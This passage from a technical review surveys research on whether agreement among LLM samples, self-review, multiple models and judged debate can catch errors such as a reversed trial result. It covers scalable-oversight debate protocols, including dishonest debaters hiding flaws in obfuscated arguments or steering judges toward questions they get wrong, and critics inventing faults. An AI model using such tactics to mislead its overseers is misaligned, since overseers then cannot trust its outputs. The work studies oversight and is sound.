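The grouping step has to put opposite claims in separate groups. Two-way entailment should do so, since "relapse rose" does not entail "relapse fell", but a measure of word similarity might group them together. *Detecting AI Hallucinations in Finance* (2025) groups two answers together only if they name mostly the same entities, their numbers match within 1% and their directions agree. The program finds directions by searching for words such as "increased", so it could easily miss a reversed cause or condition.

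Voting also ignores the reasoning. If 40 samples agree that relapse fell and give 40 different biological explanations, the vote is unanimous.

### Errors that repeat

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that a model repeats when resampled. For each wrong answer, they drew 15 more samples from the same model. They called the error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing, and inconsistent otherwise. On a set of science questions, larger models in the Qwen and Llama families made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. Self-consistent errors, which resampling cannot detect, therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' errors.

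They then tested four types of detector on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. One used the probabilities of the words in the answer. Another used P(True), the probability the model gives to "True" when asked whether its answer is true. The others were semantic entropy and a trained probe that read the model's activations. The table gives the range of AUCs across the four models and two sets of questions. The probes in the table were trained on one set and tested on the other.

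| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Word probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Probe plus a second model's hidden states | 0.89–0.95 | 0.79–0.88 |

Of the three methods that need no training, semantic entropy was the best at detecting inconsistent errors and the worst at detecting self-consistent ones. This drop follows almost directly from the definition of a self-consistent error, which has the same meaning in every sample and so the lowest possible entropy, while some correct answers vary. The drops in the other detectors are more informative because the definition doesn't require them.

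For the last row, a second model read the first model's answer, and a probe on the second model's hidden states contributed to the score. Tan and colleagues tried this because different models seldom made the same self-consistent errors. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent one. Some of the gain came from using a stronger reader. When a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model checked a 7-billion one, the best combination did not use the smaller model's hidden states. But a small Llama model also helped, even though on its own it was no better than the Qwen model, so it must have contributed different information.

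Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, measured how well agreement predicts correctness in 265,000 samples. Fifty-three people on a graduate course collected the samples by asking models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family each question 50 times. Some questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option graduate-level science questions, and others from AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers up to 999.

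The rank correlation between agreement and a correct majority was positive in every comparison but never strong. It ranged from 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA and from 0.31 to 0.59 on AIME, where wrong answers can vary more. The table shows how often high agreement was misleading on GPQA. Its rows compare GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini without step-by-step reasoning on the same questions.

| Model | Majority right | Questions with at least 80% agreement | Majority wrong on those questions |
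|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52% | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step | 58% | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 77% | 48% |

GPT-4.1 was the largest and most consistent of these models, but it was no more accurate than GPT-4.1 mini. A system that accepted its answers whenever 80% of samples agreed would have been wrong almost half the time. On 28% of the questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong in every run, even though people had written their own prompts. Some of its consistency was in choosing the same position in the list of options rather than the same content. When Ding shuffled the options, the content of its majority answer stayed the same on only 56% of questions.

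These models are old by late 2026 and do not reason at length before answering. In a small test of newer Claude models, answers with high agreement were wrong 36% of the time for Claude Opus 4.7 and 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the problem varies considerably between models. Ding also notes that a few GPQA questions seem to have a wrong answer key, which would cause some correct high-agreement answers to be counted as errors.

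More samples would not have helped much. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the same data by simulating independent samples from a model with a fixed preference among the wrong answers to each question. The simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement behind wrong majorities on GPQA and 59% to 78% on AIME. Repeated sampling from a model that favours one wrong answer can therefore account for most of the agreement. The analysis does not establish where the preference comes from.

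*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that voting hurt small models on most problems in a hard science set. It tested agreement and token entropy as ways to tell when voting was safe, and both failed.

### When a model checks its own work

A model can also review its output in a separate step. This catches a mistake only if the review applies a relevant concept correctly where the first attempt did not. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, measured how often the two steps match by having a model write something with a stated property and then judge whether its output has that property. For example, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" is correct, and then has to solve the new question.

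Researchers ran 3,951 tests on ten models, covering 491 concepts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-5.2 scored 0.13 on the "none of the above" test and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.31. The same models scored 0.86 and 0.91 when they had to write an example of a concept and then recognise it as valid.

Mancoridis and Hitzig then compared these scores with how often each model reproduced clinical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. Models with higher self-agreement also reproduced more of the mistakes, even after accounting for their scores on medical exam questions. In the fitted model, a rise of 0.1 in agreement goes with about 12% higher odds of a mistake.

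One possible reason is that a model can misuse a concept in the same way twice. If it omits the warning signs of an emergency from its advice and does not look for them when reviewing that advice, it will agree with itself. Consistent with this explanation, the link weakened substantially when the researchers dropped a test of whether a model writes and then endorses an answer with an incomplete reason. Another possible reason is a general tendency to say yes, which would raise many of the agreement scores and leave mistakes undetected. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they did not fully separate the two explanations.

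The link also held only between models. Within a single model, agreement on a concept did not predict mistakes involving it. The result comes from comparing ten models that differ in many other ways, so it does not show that making a model more consistent would cause mistakes.

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) found a nearly opposite failure, in which models treat the same error differently depending on whose it is. Tsui placed identical errors either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. One model corrected a user who wrote that 1 + 1 is 3 and explained the sum at length, but when the same claim appeared as its own answer, it stopped without correcting it.

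Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as one minus the ratio of a model's success rate on its own errors to its success rate on a user's errors. A model that corrects 28% of its own errors and 80% of a user's has a blind spot of 1 − 0.28/0.80, or 65%. The average across 14 open models that do not reason before answering was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models could often correct the error but did not start doing so unprompted. Tsui traces this to training data. In four common sets of chat examples, the typical answer contained no words that signal a correction, such as "wait" or "however", while examples written by reasoning models contained dozens.

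This suggests presenting a model's output to it as someone else's work, as judge prompts usually do. But the 64.5% figure is for planted errors. When Tsui showed models errors they had made themselves and left uncorrected, but attributed those errors to a user, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. A fresh prompt can get a model to correct errors it would otherwise leave, but it does not supply knowledge the model lacks.

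Training can also increase consistency without improving judgement. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, trained a small model on moral dilemmas by rewarding the arguments that the model itself rated highest. Afterwards, reversing the order of two options changed its verdict in 6.6% of ambiguous cases, down from 14.3%, but its accuracy at identifying the morals of fables fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

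### Agreement between different models

Asking a second model should help if it makes different mistakes from the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) tested hundreds of models and found that pairs often chose the same wrong answer, especially when both models were accurate or had features in common. Zhang and colleagues cite an agreement rate of 60% when two models are both wrong. With three equally attractive wrong options, they would agree 33% of the time by chance.

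Models from different companies also give the same wrong answers. Ding found that GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both missed 14 GPQA questions and chose the same wrong option on ten of them, about twice as many as expected by chance. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but there was no way to tell which one from the vote.

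Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate two causes of shared mistakes. Let p₁ and p₂ be the false positive rates of two models that assess the same claims, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. The share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, both accept the same false claim 4% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, this rises to 9.8%. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers it only to 8.2%, whereas halving both error rates with the correlation still at 0.36 lowers it to 4.2%.

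The researchers found a similar pattern in 15 open models, using probes to read each model's verdicts from its activations. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share was 8.4% for pairs within a family and 8.9% for pairs across families, a difference that could be due to chance. A more accurate second model may therefore be a better choice than one that is merely from a different family.

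Gorbett and colleagues also gave each model pairs of opposite claims, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "smaller". If two models both accept both claims, they must share an error, and a consistency check can reveal this without an answer key. If both accept the false claim and reject the true one, they share a reversal, but the check cannot detect it because, without the key, their verdicts look the same as two correct ones. Gorbett and colleagues prove that one cannot tell from unlabelled verdicts how common such shared reversals are.

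After the researchers corrected for a tendency to say yes, contradictions exposed 30% to 78% of the errors that pairs of models shared in their text outputs, depending on the data set. Two judges would pass the check if both answered that relapse rose on the drug and denied that it fell.

### When models discuss their answers

Models can also read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds, with no separate judge. The group's answer is usually the one most models give in the final round. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) studied teams of ten agents over three rounds, at first with ten copies of one small model. It concludes that the agents did better when each corrected its own answer alone than when they debated without guidance.

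Mixing two models in a debate team did not reliably help. In six of eight comparisons, the mixed team did worse than a team made up only of the better model. On a set of arithmetic word problems, Qwen agents reached 58.8% after debating among themselves but 33.7% after debating with Llama agents. One exception was a team of Llama and Ministral agents, which reached 62.0% on the same problems, while the two models reached 39.3% and 20.7% separately. Correct answers could also disappear during debate. In one setting, the share of questions that at least one agent answered correctly fell from 73.5% to 65.5%.

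Other studies find that discussion increases agreement much more than accuracy:

- In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), debate among three agents gave limited gains over an initial vote but consistently increased unanimous wrong answers. After 12 rounds, the three were worth only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 when each had reflected alone.
- In *From Debate to Decision* (2026), the share of initially disputed questions that ended in a unanimous wrong answer rose from 14.2% after one round to 23.9% after three.
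- *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had teams of five estimate unknown quantities. Discussion cut the spread of their estimates by 93%, but the final error was only 2.1% below that of a single agent, at 15 times the cost. A fault in the software sometimes showed agents a wrong version of a colleague's number, so the benefit of discussion may be slightly understated.

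Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, gave model agents the initial answers of people who had discussed a logic puzzle in groups. The agents reached full consensus 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the people had. When Shao changed the puzzle so that the models could not rely on a memorised answer, agents that reasoned first agreed almost unanimously, mostly on wrong answers.

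Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, offer a model of when discussion can rescue a group that starts out wrong. An agent that disagrees with the majority hides this with probability c, and after hiding it adopts the majority's answer with probability a. An agent that states its view may reconsider when it sees others disagree, and γ is the net rate at which reconsidering leads to the right answer. A small correct minority grows only if (1 − c)γ is greater than ca, which means that c must be below

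c* = γ / (γ + a).

If γ is 0.6 and a is 0.5, discussion can correct the group as long as agents hide less than 55% of their disagreements. The model assumes that reconsidering tends to lead to the right answer. If the agents share a misconception, γ may be negative, in which case disclosing disagreements does not help.

In tests on nine models, with different clues given to each agent, discussion helped less the further c rose above the threshold. Models that reason before answering hid fewer disagreements but adopted the majority's answer more readily, so their c stayed above the threshold even when they were told to be honest. Turning off their reasoning increased the gain from discussion. That gain is measured against the same group's initial vote, so it does not mean that groups are more accurate overall without reasoning.

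#### Agreement on the answer but not the reasons

Agents can also agree on an answer for incompatible reasons. *The Consistency Illusion* (Wang and Yang, 2026) gives the example of three agents that recommend atropine for a dangerously slow heartbeat. One correctly explains that the drug blocks muscarinic receptors, another says it stimulates a different receptor, and the third says it inhibits an enzyme. Because all three give the correct answer, a vote would not detect the two false explanations.

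Wang and Yang measured how debate affects the reasoning of agents that agree. On a set of open-ended medical questions, contradictions between their steps fell from 14.4% to 5.4%, but the similarity of their reasoning also fell, from 0.801 to 0.769.

The fall in similarity is small, and the fall in contradictions is uncertain. The analysis leaves out the 14% of questions on which no two agents agreed after debate. If all of those counted as contradictory, contradictions would be more common after debate than among agents that voted independently. The similarity measure also correlated only weakly with expert ratings (0.31). A stricter protocol, which required agents to name a medical fact behind each claim and respond to specific claims by others, raised similarity to 0.914. This makes explanations easier to compare, but similar reasoning can still be wrong.

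### Separating good revisions from bad ones

Hu argues in *One Axis, No Brake* that keeping only the revisions that fix mistakes is as hard as the original problem. When a question has one right answer, a revision does harm exactly when it changes a first answer that was right. A filter that could identify the harmful revisions could therefore also identify which first answers were right.

In Hu's example, a model is asked why an ice cube melts in someone's hand and correctly answers that heat moves from the hand to the ice. After being shown that three other agents chose the opposite direction, it switches to their answer. To block this change, a filter would need to identify the correct direction of heat flow.

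The argument does not establish how well a model's correctness can be predicted from its own signals. Across six model families, the best signals, such as stated confidence and hidden states, predicted correctness with AUCs of 0.64 to 0.89. To catch about 95% of harmful changes, a confidence-based filter had to block most of the useful ones too. As a result, groups of agents often failed to correct an initial wrong majority. On one set of questions, groups that began mostly wrong ended right at most 32% of the time, compared with 71% to 100% for groups that began mostly right. Increasing the group size from six agents to 24 made no difference.

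Hu's agents saw only how others had voted, without any arguments, so the experiments show the effect of social pressure alone. A good argument might help a model recognise the right answer, which would be consistent with the theorem because the argument would supply the missing knowledge.

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Not All Flips Are Conformity* that 37% of agents' answers changed on a second attempt even when the agents saw nothing from their peers, so a changed answer is weak evidence of persuasion. Of the answers that were otherwise stable, 29.3% switched to a peer's answer. Discouraging such switches reduced both good and bad changes, with no detectable gain in accuracy.

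### Where agreement is useful

Agreement is most informative when errors vary between samples. Semantic entropy separated inconsistent errors from right answers with AUCs of up to 0.92, so resampling is a reasonable way to catch a model that usually reads a trial correctly but sometimes misreads it. The samples have to come from fresh readings of the trial report, because a model that only rewords its earlier summary will repeat any error in it.

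Disagreement between models is often easier to use than agreement. If two models give opposite directions for the same result, at least one is wrong, and someone can look up the correct direction. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests with probes, disagreement exposed about 40% of the more accurate model's errors.

Agreement can also save computing time. Ding found that stopping once a consensus had formed used 60% fewer samples with no increase in errors. *HCP-MAD* (2026) applies a similar idea to pairs of different models. If their first answers match, the system tends to accept the answer, and it reserves longer discussion for the remaining questions. The paper reports that a high proportion of the matching answers were correct. This works best on easier questions, where most answers are already right.

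Labelled examples can make agreement safer to act on. *From Debate to Decision* uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that keeps enough candidate answers to include the right one at a chosen rate, such as 95% of the time. The number to keep is calibrated on questions with known answers. If more than one candidate remains, the system sends the question to a person, even when the agents are unanimous. At the 95% setting, this flagged 81.9% of the unanimous wrong answers. The 95% guarantee holds only if new questions resemble the labelled ones, which someone must first label with the right answers.

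## Debate before a judge

In a judged debate, unlike a group discussion, a person or a weaker model outside the argument makes the decision. The judge only has to decide who is right about the point in dispute, not solve the problem, so debate helps most when the dispute narrows to something the judge can check.

### Narrowing an argument to one step

Suppose the drug arm of the relapse trial had 1,024 patients, and 205 of them (about 20%) relapsed. The proposer, the debater who gives the answer, claims that 307 (about 30%) did. The judge has time to read only one patient's record.

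The proposer has to split its claim in two. It states that 101 of the first 512 patients relapsed and 206 of the other 512. The judge checks only that 101 and 206 make 307. Since the total is false, at least one of the two counts must be false, and the critic, which has counted the relapses, disputes the second. The proposer then splits the 206 between two groups of 256 patients, and so on. Each round halves the number of patients in dispute, so after ten rounds only one of the 1,024 is left. The proposer claims that this patient relapsed, the critic denies it, and the judge reads the patient's record. The judge has then done ten additions and read one record, and for a million patients the debate would take 20 rounds.

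Irving and colleagues describe the same procedure for counting prime numbers and for checking long simulations, where the proposer states the result at the midpoint and the critic chooses the half that contains the error. They also prove a general theorem. Let H(q, x) be a judge's verdict on question q after reading statement x. With a single debater, a true claim needs some x that makes H accept. With a critic, x must also survive every possible reply y:

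∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for all". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who can only check one debater's solution is limited to NP, which most computer scientists believe is much smaller.

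The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge applies its rule without error. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect real systems to solve every problem in PSPACE. In practice, the evidence that debaters reveal must also be genuine. If the proposer could forge the last patient's record, the ten rounds would achieve nothing. Irving and colleagues' one experiment met this condition because the debaters revealed real pixels of a handwritten digit to a weak image classifier. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

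### Debaters with limited computing power

Real debaters have limited computing power, and an honest debater might need far more than a dishonest one. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols that avoid this problem. For a task of T steps, the honest debater needs a number of steps proportional to T log T, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of questions the human judge must answer doesn't grow with T. In the simplest version, the proposer writes out every step, the critic names a faulty one, and the judge checks only that step. The debaters can also question separate copies of each other, which makes it harder to keep a false story consistent.

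People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so a second theorem treats human judgement as random. In its example, a model reviews the research on caffeine and learning. The proposer excludes a study as flawed and predicts that 75% of human raters would agree. If the critic objects, the raters consider only that study, and the proposer wins if its prediction was close enough.

This theorem requires a limit on how errors accumulate. If the raters' probabilities shift by at most δ, the probability of the final answer must shift by less than Kδ. The number of human judgements needed grows with K². In the worst case, K is as large as the number of steps, and debate no longer reduces the amount of human judgement needed. Even when K is 1, the constants in the published protocol imply about 20 million judgements of the disputed step. The theorem therefore shows how the number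 of judgements grows with the task, but it can't be used to estimate how many would be needed in practice.

Two further assumptions matter for reversed outputs. A person must be able to check all of the working, given enough time, and the judge must be reliable on average about whichever step the critic disputes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when the judge is consistently wrong about some questions, and a dishonest debater would have an incentive to steer the argument towards those questions.

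### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In the patient example, the critic could count the relapses in each half, but sometimes a critic knows that an argument is wrong and can't find the false step. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a very large number that is the product of two primes. Both debaters can run a fast test to show that the number isn't prime, but no one knows an efficient way to find its factors. A dishonest proposer claims that it is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains one. The critic knows that at least one of these claims is false but can only guess which. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. It has also appeared in experiments that Barnes described in 2020.

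The 2023 protocols avoid the problem by making the proposer write everything out, which gives up much of the efficiency of narrowing. Prover-estimator debate keeps the narrowing but has the critic, now called the estimator, give each subclaim a probability of being true. The proposer, or prover, must then choose a subclaim and say whether its probability is too high or too low.

Suppose that one of ten subclaims is false and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. The prover picks one, which is probably true, so the estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw again in the next round, the error is at most one percentage point. Because the prover's reward is proportional to the error, hiding the flaw brings it almost no reward. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator with computing effort comparable to a dishonest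 prover's can, on average, keep the prover from gaining much advantage.

The protocol puts a burden on honest provers by requiring their arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if changing the probability of each subclaim by at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the majority changes only when a quarter of the favourable ones turn out to be wrong, so ρ is 4. An argument that needs all of 100 claims to be true has a ρ of 100, and the protocol may reject it even when it is correct. The guaranteed payoff for an honest prover is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels. With ρ at 4 and five levels, the payoff is 1/4,096, which could be too weak a signal to train on.

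The July 2026 version of the paper also corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint. Other theorists do without the critic. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), for example, studies protocols in which a single prover answers the judge's challenges.

### Earlier trials and human judges

The first trials with people, in 2022, used short debates about long reading passages and found no improvement in the judges' accuracy. Results improved once debaters could quote a passage that the judge could not see. With this setup, Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and that more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts. Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested debate on mathematics, code, logic and images, with little hidden from the judge in most tasks, and found smaller gains over consultancy. Elasky and colleagues infer that some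 of the early benefit came from finding evidence for the judge rather than from better checking.

The baseline in many of these trials was also weak, because researchers assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that, in consultancies with human participants, many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. A critic who can quote the same passage would counter this tactic.

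In 2025, Rahman and colleagues had people with mainstream or sceptical beliefs judge claims about COVID-19, and found debate more helpful than consultancy. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, using ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single consultant instead of a debate, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be chance.

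The gain is encouraging, but the final accuracy of 57.6% is modest. The percentages fit a group of about 92 judges, which is so small that this accuracy is hard to distinguish from chance. The debate group also started ten points lower than the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. Carro and colleagues say that the benefit carries over to related questions the debate did not cover, but the rise in accuracy on those questions, from 50.6% to 58.4%, was not statistically significant.

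Debate had mixed effects on model judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the drop was not quite statistically significant. In panels of similar model judges, judges in a correct minority abandoned their answer more often than judges with a wrong answer corrected theirs, even when the correct minority was more confident.

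A weak judge may find debaters easier to follow when they cooperate. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement step by step instead of arguing to win. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest judge's performance by 6.3% on average but reduced that of two stronger judges by 3.7% and 2.8%.

### Debate over code and logic puzzles

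Elasky and colleagues asked whether debate still helps when the judge sees the whole problem and the proposed answer. They used 976 programming problems, with hidden tests to check the solutions, and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows several pairs of coloured grids related by an unstated rule. The solver must apply the rule to a new grid, and an answer is right only if every cell matches.

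The proposer wrote a solution. The critic, another instance of the same model, read it and either agreed or disagreed, giving its reasons. Both debaters then gave two rounds of simultaneous speeches, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. In the consultancy baseline, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

The table gives each judge's macro-F1 and false positive rate. Elasky and colleagues report false positives as a share of all answers, so the rates here are their figures divided by the share of answers that were wrong. The consultancy rate in the last row is approximate because that run covered extra problems.

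| Debater and judge | Task | Macro-F1, consultancy | Macro-F1, debate | Gain in points (95% interval) | False positives, consultancy | False positives, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) | 61% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 0.766 | 0.906 | 14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) | 49% | 22% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 0.615 | 0.773 | 15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) | 70% | 47% |
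| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.777 | 0.791 | 1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) | 42% | 42% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.741 | 0.739 | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) | 38% | 43% |

Debate helped three of the five judges substantially and made no reliable difference to the other two. For those three, false positives (wrong answers the judge accepted) fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points as a share of all answers, or by 23 to 28 points as a share of wrong answers. These judges rejected fewer than 5% of correct answers with or without the critic. Even after the debate, they accepted between a fifth and nearly half of the wrong answers.

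One programming problem asked for a tree, a branching network of n points, with a given total of subtree sizes. The proposer's program treated any total of n or more as possible, although the smallest possible total is 2n − 1. When it was shown only the solution, Qwen3.5-35B reran the examples from the problem statement and accepted the solution. When the critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge derived it independently, built a new test case, found that the program produced a tree with the wrong total, and rejected the solution.

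Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first message. When the judge saw only the solution and that message, it reached the same verdict as after a full debate in 94% to 99% of cases on the three successful pairings. Extra text from the proposer's side did not provide the same benefit. In a preliminary test on code, a second independent consultant did not detectably help the larger Qwen judge and lowered the smaller one's score by 5.6 points.

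### When a critic improves the verdict

Elasky and colleagues propose that success requires a critic that is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and a judge that checks the critic's claims instead of merely summarising them.

The five pairings differ clearly on the first condition. Success depended on the critic's advantage over a judge that saw only the answer. This advantage was slightly negative for the gpt-oss pairing and 0.7 points for the smaller Qwen pairing, so those two critics could contribute almost nothing. In all five pairings, the debater was better at checking solutions than at producing them, so that ability alone did not predict success.

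To test the second condition, Claude Opus labelled samples of the judges' reasoning by whether the judges had checked anything themselves. Among correct verdicts in full debates, the three judges that benefited had checked in 91% to 100% of cases. The gpt-oss judge checked in 82% of cases under consultancy but only 31% when a critic was present, and the smaller Qwen judge fell from 67% to 53%. No person verified these labels, but the fall for gpt-oss is too large for ordinary labelling noise to explain.

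In one debate, for example, the program under review printed 4 instead of 1 for an input of zero. The critic named that input but misquoted the program's output. The gpt-oss judge replied with a table that wrongly listed a special rule for zero in the program, and accepted the solution with 99% confidence.

The experiment can't show whether each condition matters separately, because it had only five pairings and both conditions failed in the same two. A later account of the project, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), makes the second condition look less secure. On the code problems, the larger Qwen judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of that gap is probably because questions that the critic gets wrong are also harder for the judge. But the researchers suspect that the judge mostly adopted the critic's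 view despite instructions to verify the solution, so a judge's visible checking may not mean that its verdict is independent.

How much debate improves on consultancy depends heavily on the judge. When Elasky and colleagues had the larger Qwen pairing's transcripts judged again with a simpler prompt, the gain fell from 14.0 points to 7.3. With the original prompt and a judge of the same size as the critic, it fell to 3.3. In both cases the score after debate barely changed, while the score after consultancy rose towards it. Debate seems to bring a weak judge up to about the critic's level, so a judge already at that level gains little.

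### Inherited frames and invented faults

On the logic puzzles, 89% to 100% of the false positives reviewed occurred because the judge accepted the proposer's rule and checked the answer against that rule instead of against the puzzle. Elasky and colleagues call this frame inheritance.

In one puzzle, a consultant claimed that the output consisted of four copies of the input, two of them mirrored. The judge confirmed row by row that the answer fitted this description and accepted it, although 165 cells were wrong. The judge never tested the description on a worked example that contradicted it. In the debate on the same puzzle, the critic questioned the duplicated copies and then dropped the point. The judge checked the point against the examples, found that each output contained the input only once, and rejected the answer.

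On code, the two judges that gained nothing from debate made a cruder mistake in 92% to 100% of their false positives. They relied on the transcript without checking for themselves, most often by repeating a debater's claims as though that verified them.

In 67% to 100% of false negatives, depending on the pairing and format, the judge had instead built a plausible argument for rejecting a correct answer. In one debate, both debaters correctly described how a program worked, but the judge decided that the program would overwrite the wrong entry in a list, even though the line just above the supposed fault prevented this. Elasky and colleagues call such verdicts rationalised, but the label doesn't establish that the judge chose a verdict first and found reasons afterwards. An honest mistake in reasoning could look the same. The reviewing model also had separate instructions for each type of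 error, which revealed that these verdicts were wrong.

Critics also invented faults, objecting to a correct answer in 0.8% to 1.7% of logic debates and 3.0% to 10.7% of code debates. A false rule for a logic puzzle is hard to make plausible because it has to fit several worked examples that the judge can see, whereas a false account of what a program does is much easier to believe if nobody runs the program. One critic traced a correct program but left out a line that reduced a counter, and concluded that the output would be −1 instead of 3. When the proposer pointed out the omission, the critic repeated its trace. Different models worked on the two kinds of task, which may explain some of the difference.

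### The added mathematics results

The revised account of the project adds more than 700 competition mathematics problems for each of three pairings. The table gives the judges' macro-F1.

| Debater and judge | Answer only | Consultancy | Answer and critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
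| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Elasky and colleagues count the first two rows as successes because debate beat consultancy by 15.5 and 6.4 points. But all three judges did worse with consultancy than with the answer alone. Compared with the answer alone, full debate gained 4.9 points in the first row, made almost no difference in the second and lost 5.0 in the third. Much of debate's apparent benefit on mathematics therefore comes from undoing the harm of a one-sided defence. The successes on code and logic hold against either baseline, since debate beat the answer alone by at least 15 points in each.

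A reader of the post objected that macro-F1 favours judges whose verdicts are evenly split, which could overstate debate's benefit, since consultancy makes judges agree more. The researchers replied by reporting balanced accuracy, which such a tendency can't inflate. It rose by 14.3 points on code for the larger Qwen pairing, by 14.0 and 13.1 on logic, and by 6.3 and 5.8 for the first two rows on mathematics. The reader also argued that a critic who is free to agree is closer to a grading aid than to adversarial debate. That description is fair, so these results provide little evidence about debaters who have to oppose each other.

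Scoring mathematical debates by the final answer can also miss unjustified steps. In a pilot debate, the proposer reached the right number, but its central step assumed without proof that a certain sequence was the extreme case. The critic accepted the assumption and checked only the arithmetic. The verdict still counted as correct, so a high score here does not show that debate catches rationalised outputs.

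### The relapse summary in a debate

Suppose a proposer defends the summary stating that relapse rose from 20% to 30% on the drug. If neither the critic nor the judge can see the trial report, the debate can only be about plausibility. The critic might doubt that a drug would reach a trial if it made the disease worse, and the proposer could reply with the immune-cell explanation. The judge still couldn't tell from this exchange which group had which relapse rate.

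A critic with the report can easily meet the first condition by quoting the row of the results table that gives 30% for placebo and 20% for the drug. This narrows the dispute from a paragraph of medicine to the labels on two numbers. To meet the second condition, the judge has to read the row directly, or at least get the quotation from a system that guarantees it is genuine. A judge that only notes that "the critic disputes the direction" still can't tell who is right.

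The debate could still fail if the critic inherits the proposer's framing. Suppose the proposer mislabels the first column as the drug group. A critic that accepts this will confirm that both percentages appear in the table and that the first is higher. Every check will pass because it starts from the reversed labels. To avoid this, the critic has to read the column headings before it reads the proposer's account of them.

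A critic could show that the explanation about immune cells is speculative without questioning the direction of the result. The judge might then reject the explanation but keep the reversed finding. The reversal would be harder to miss if the judge had to give separate verdicts on the finding and the explanation, as Zhang and Wu asked their judge to do.

### When proposer and critic miss the same error

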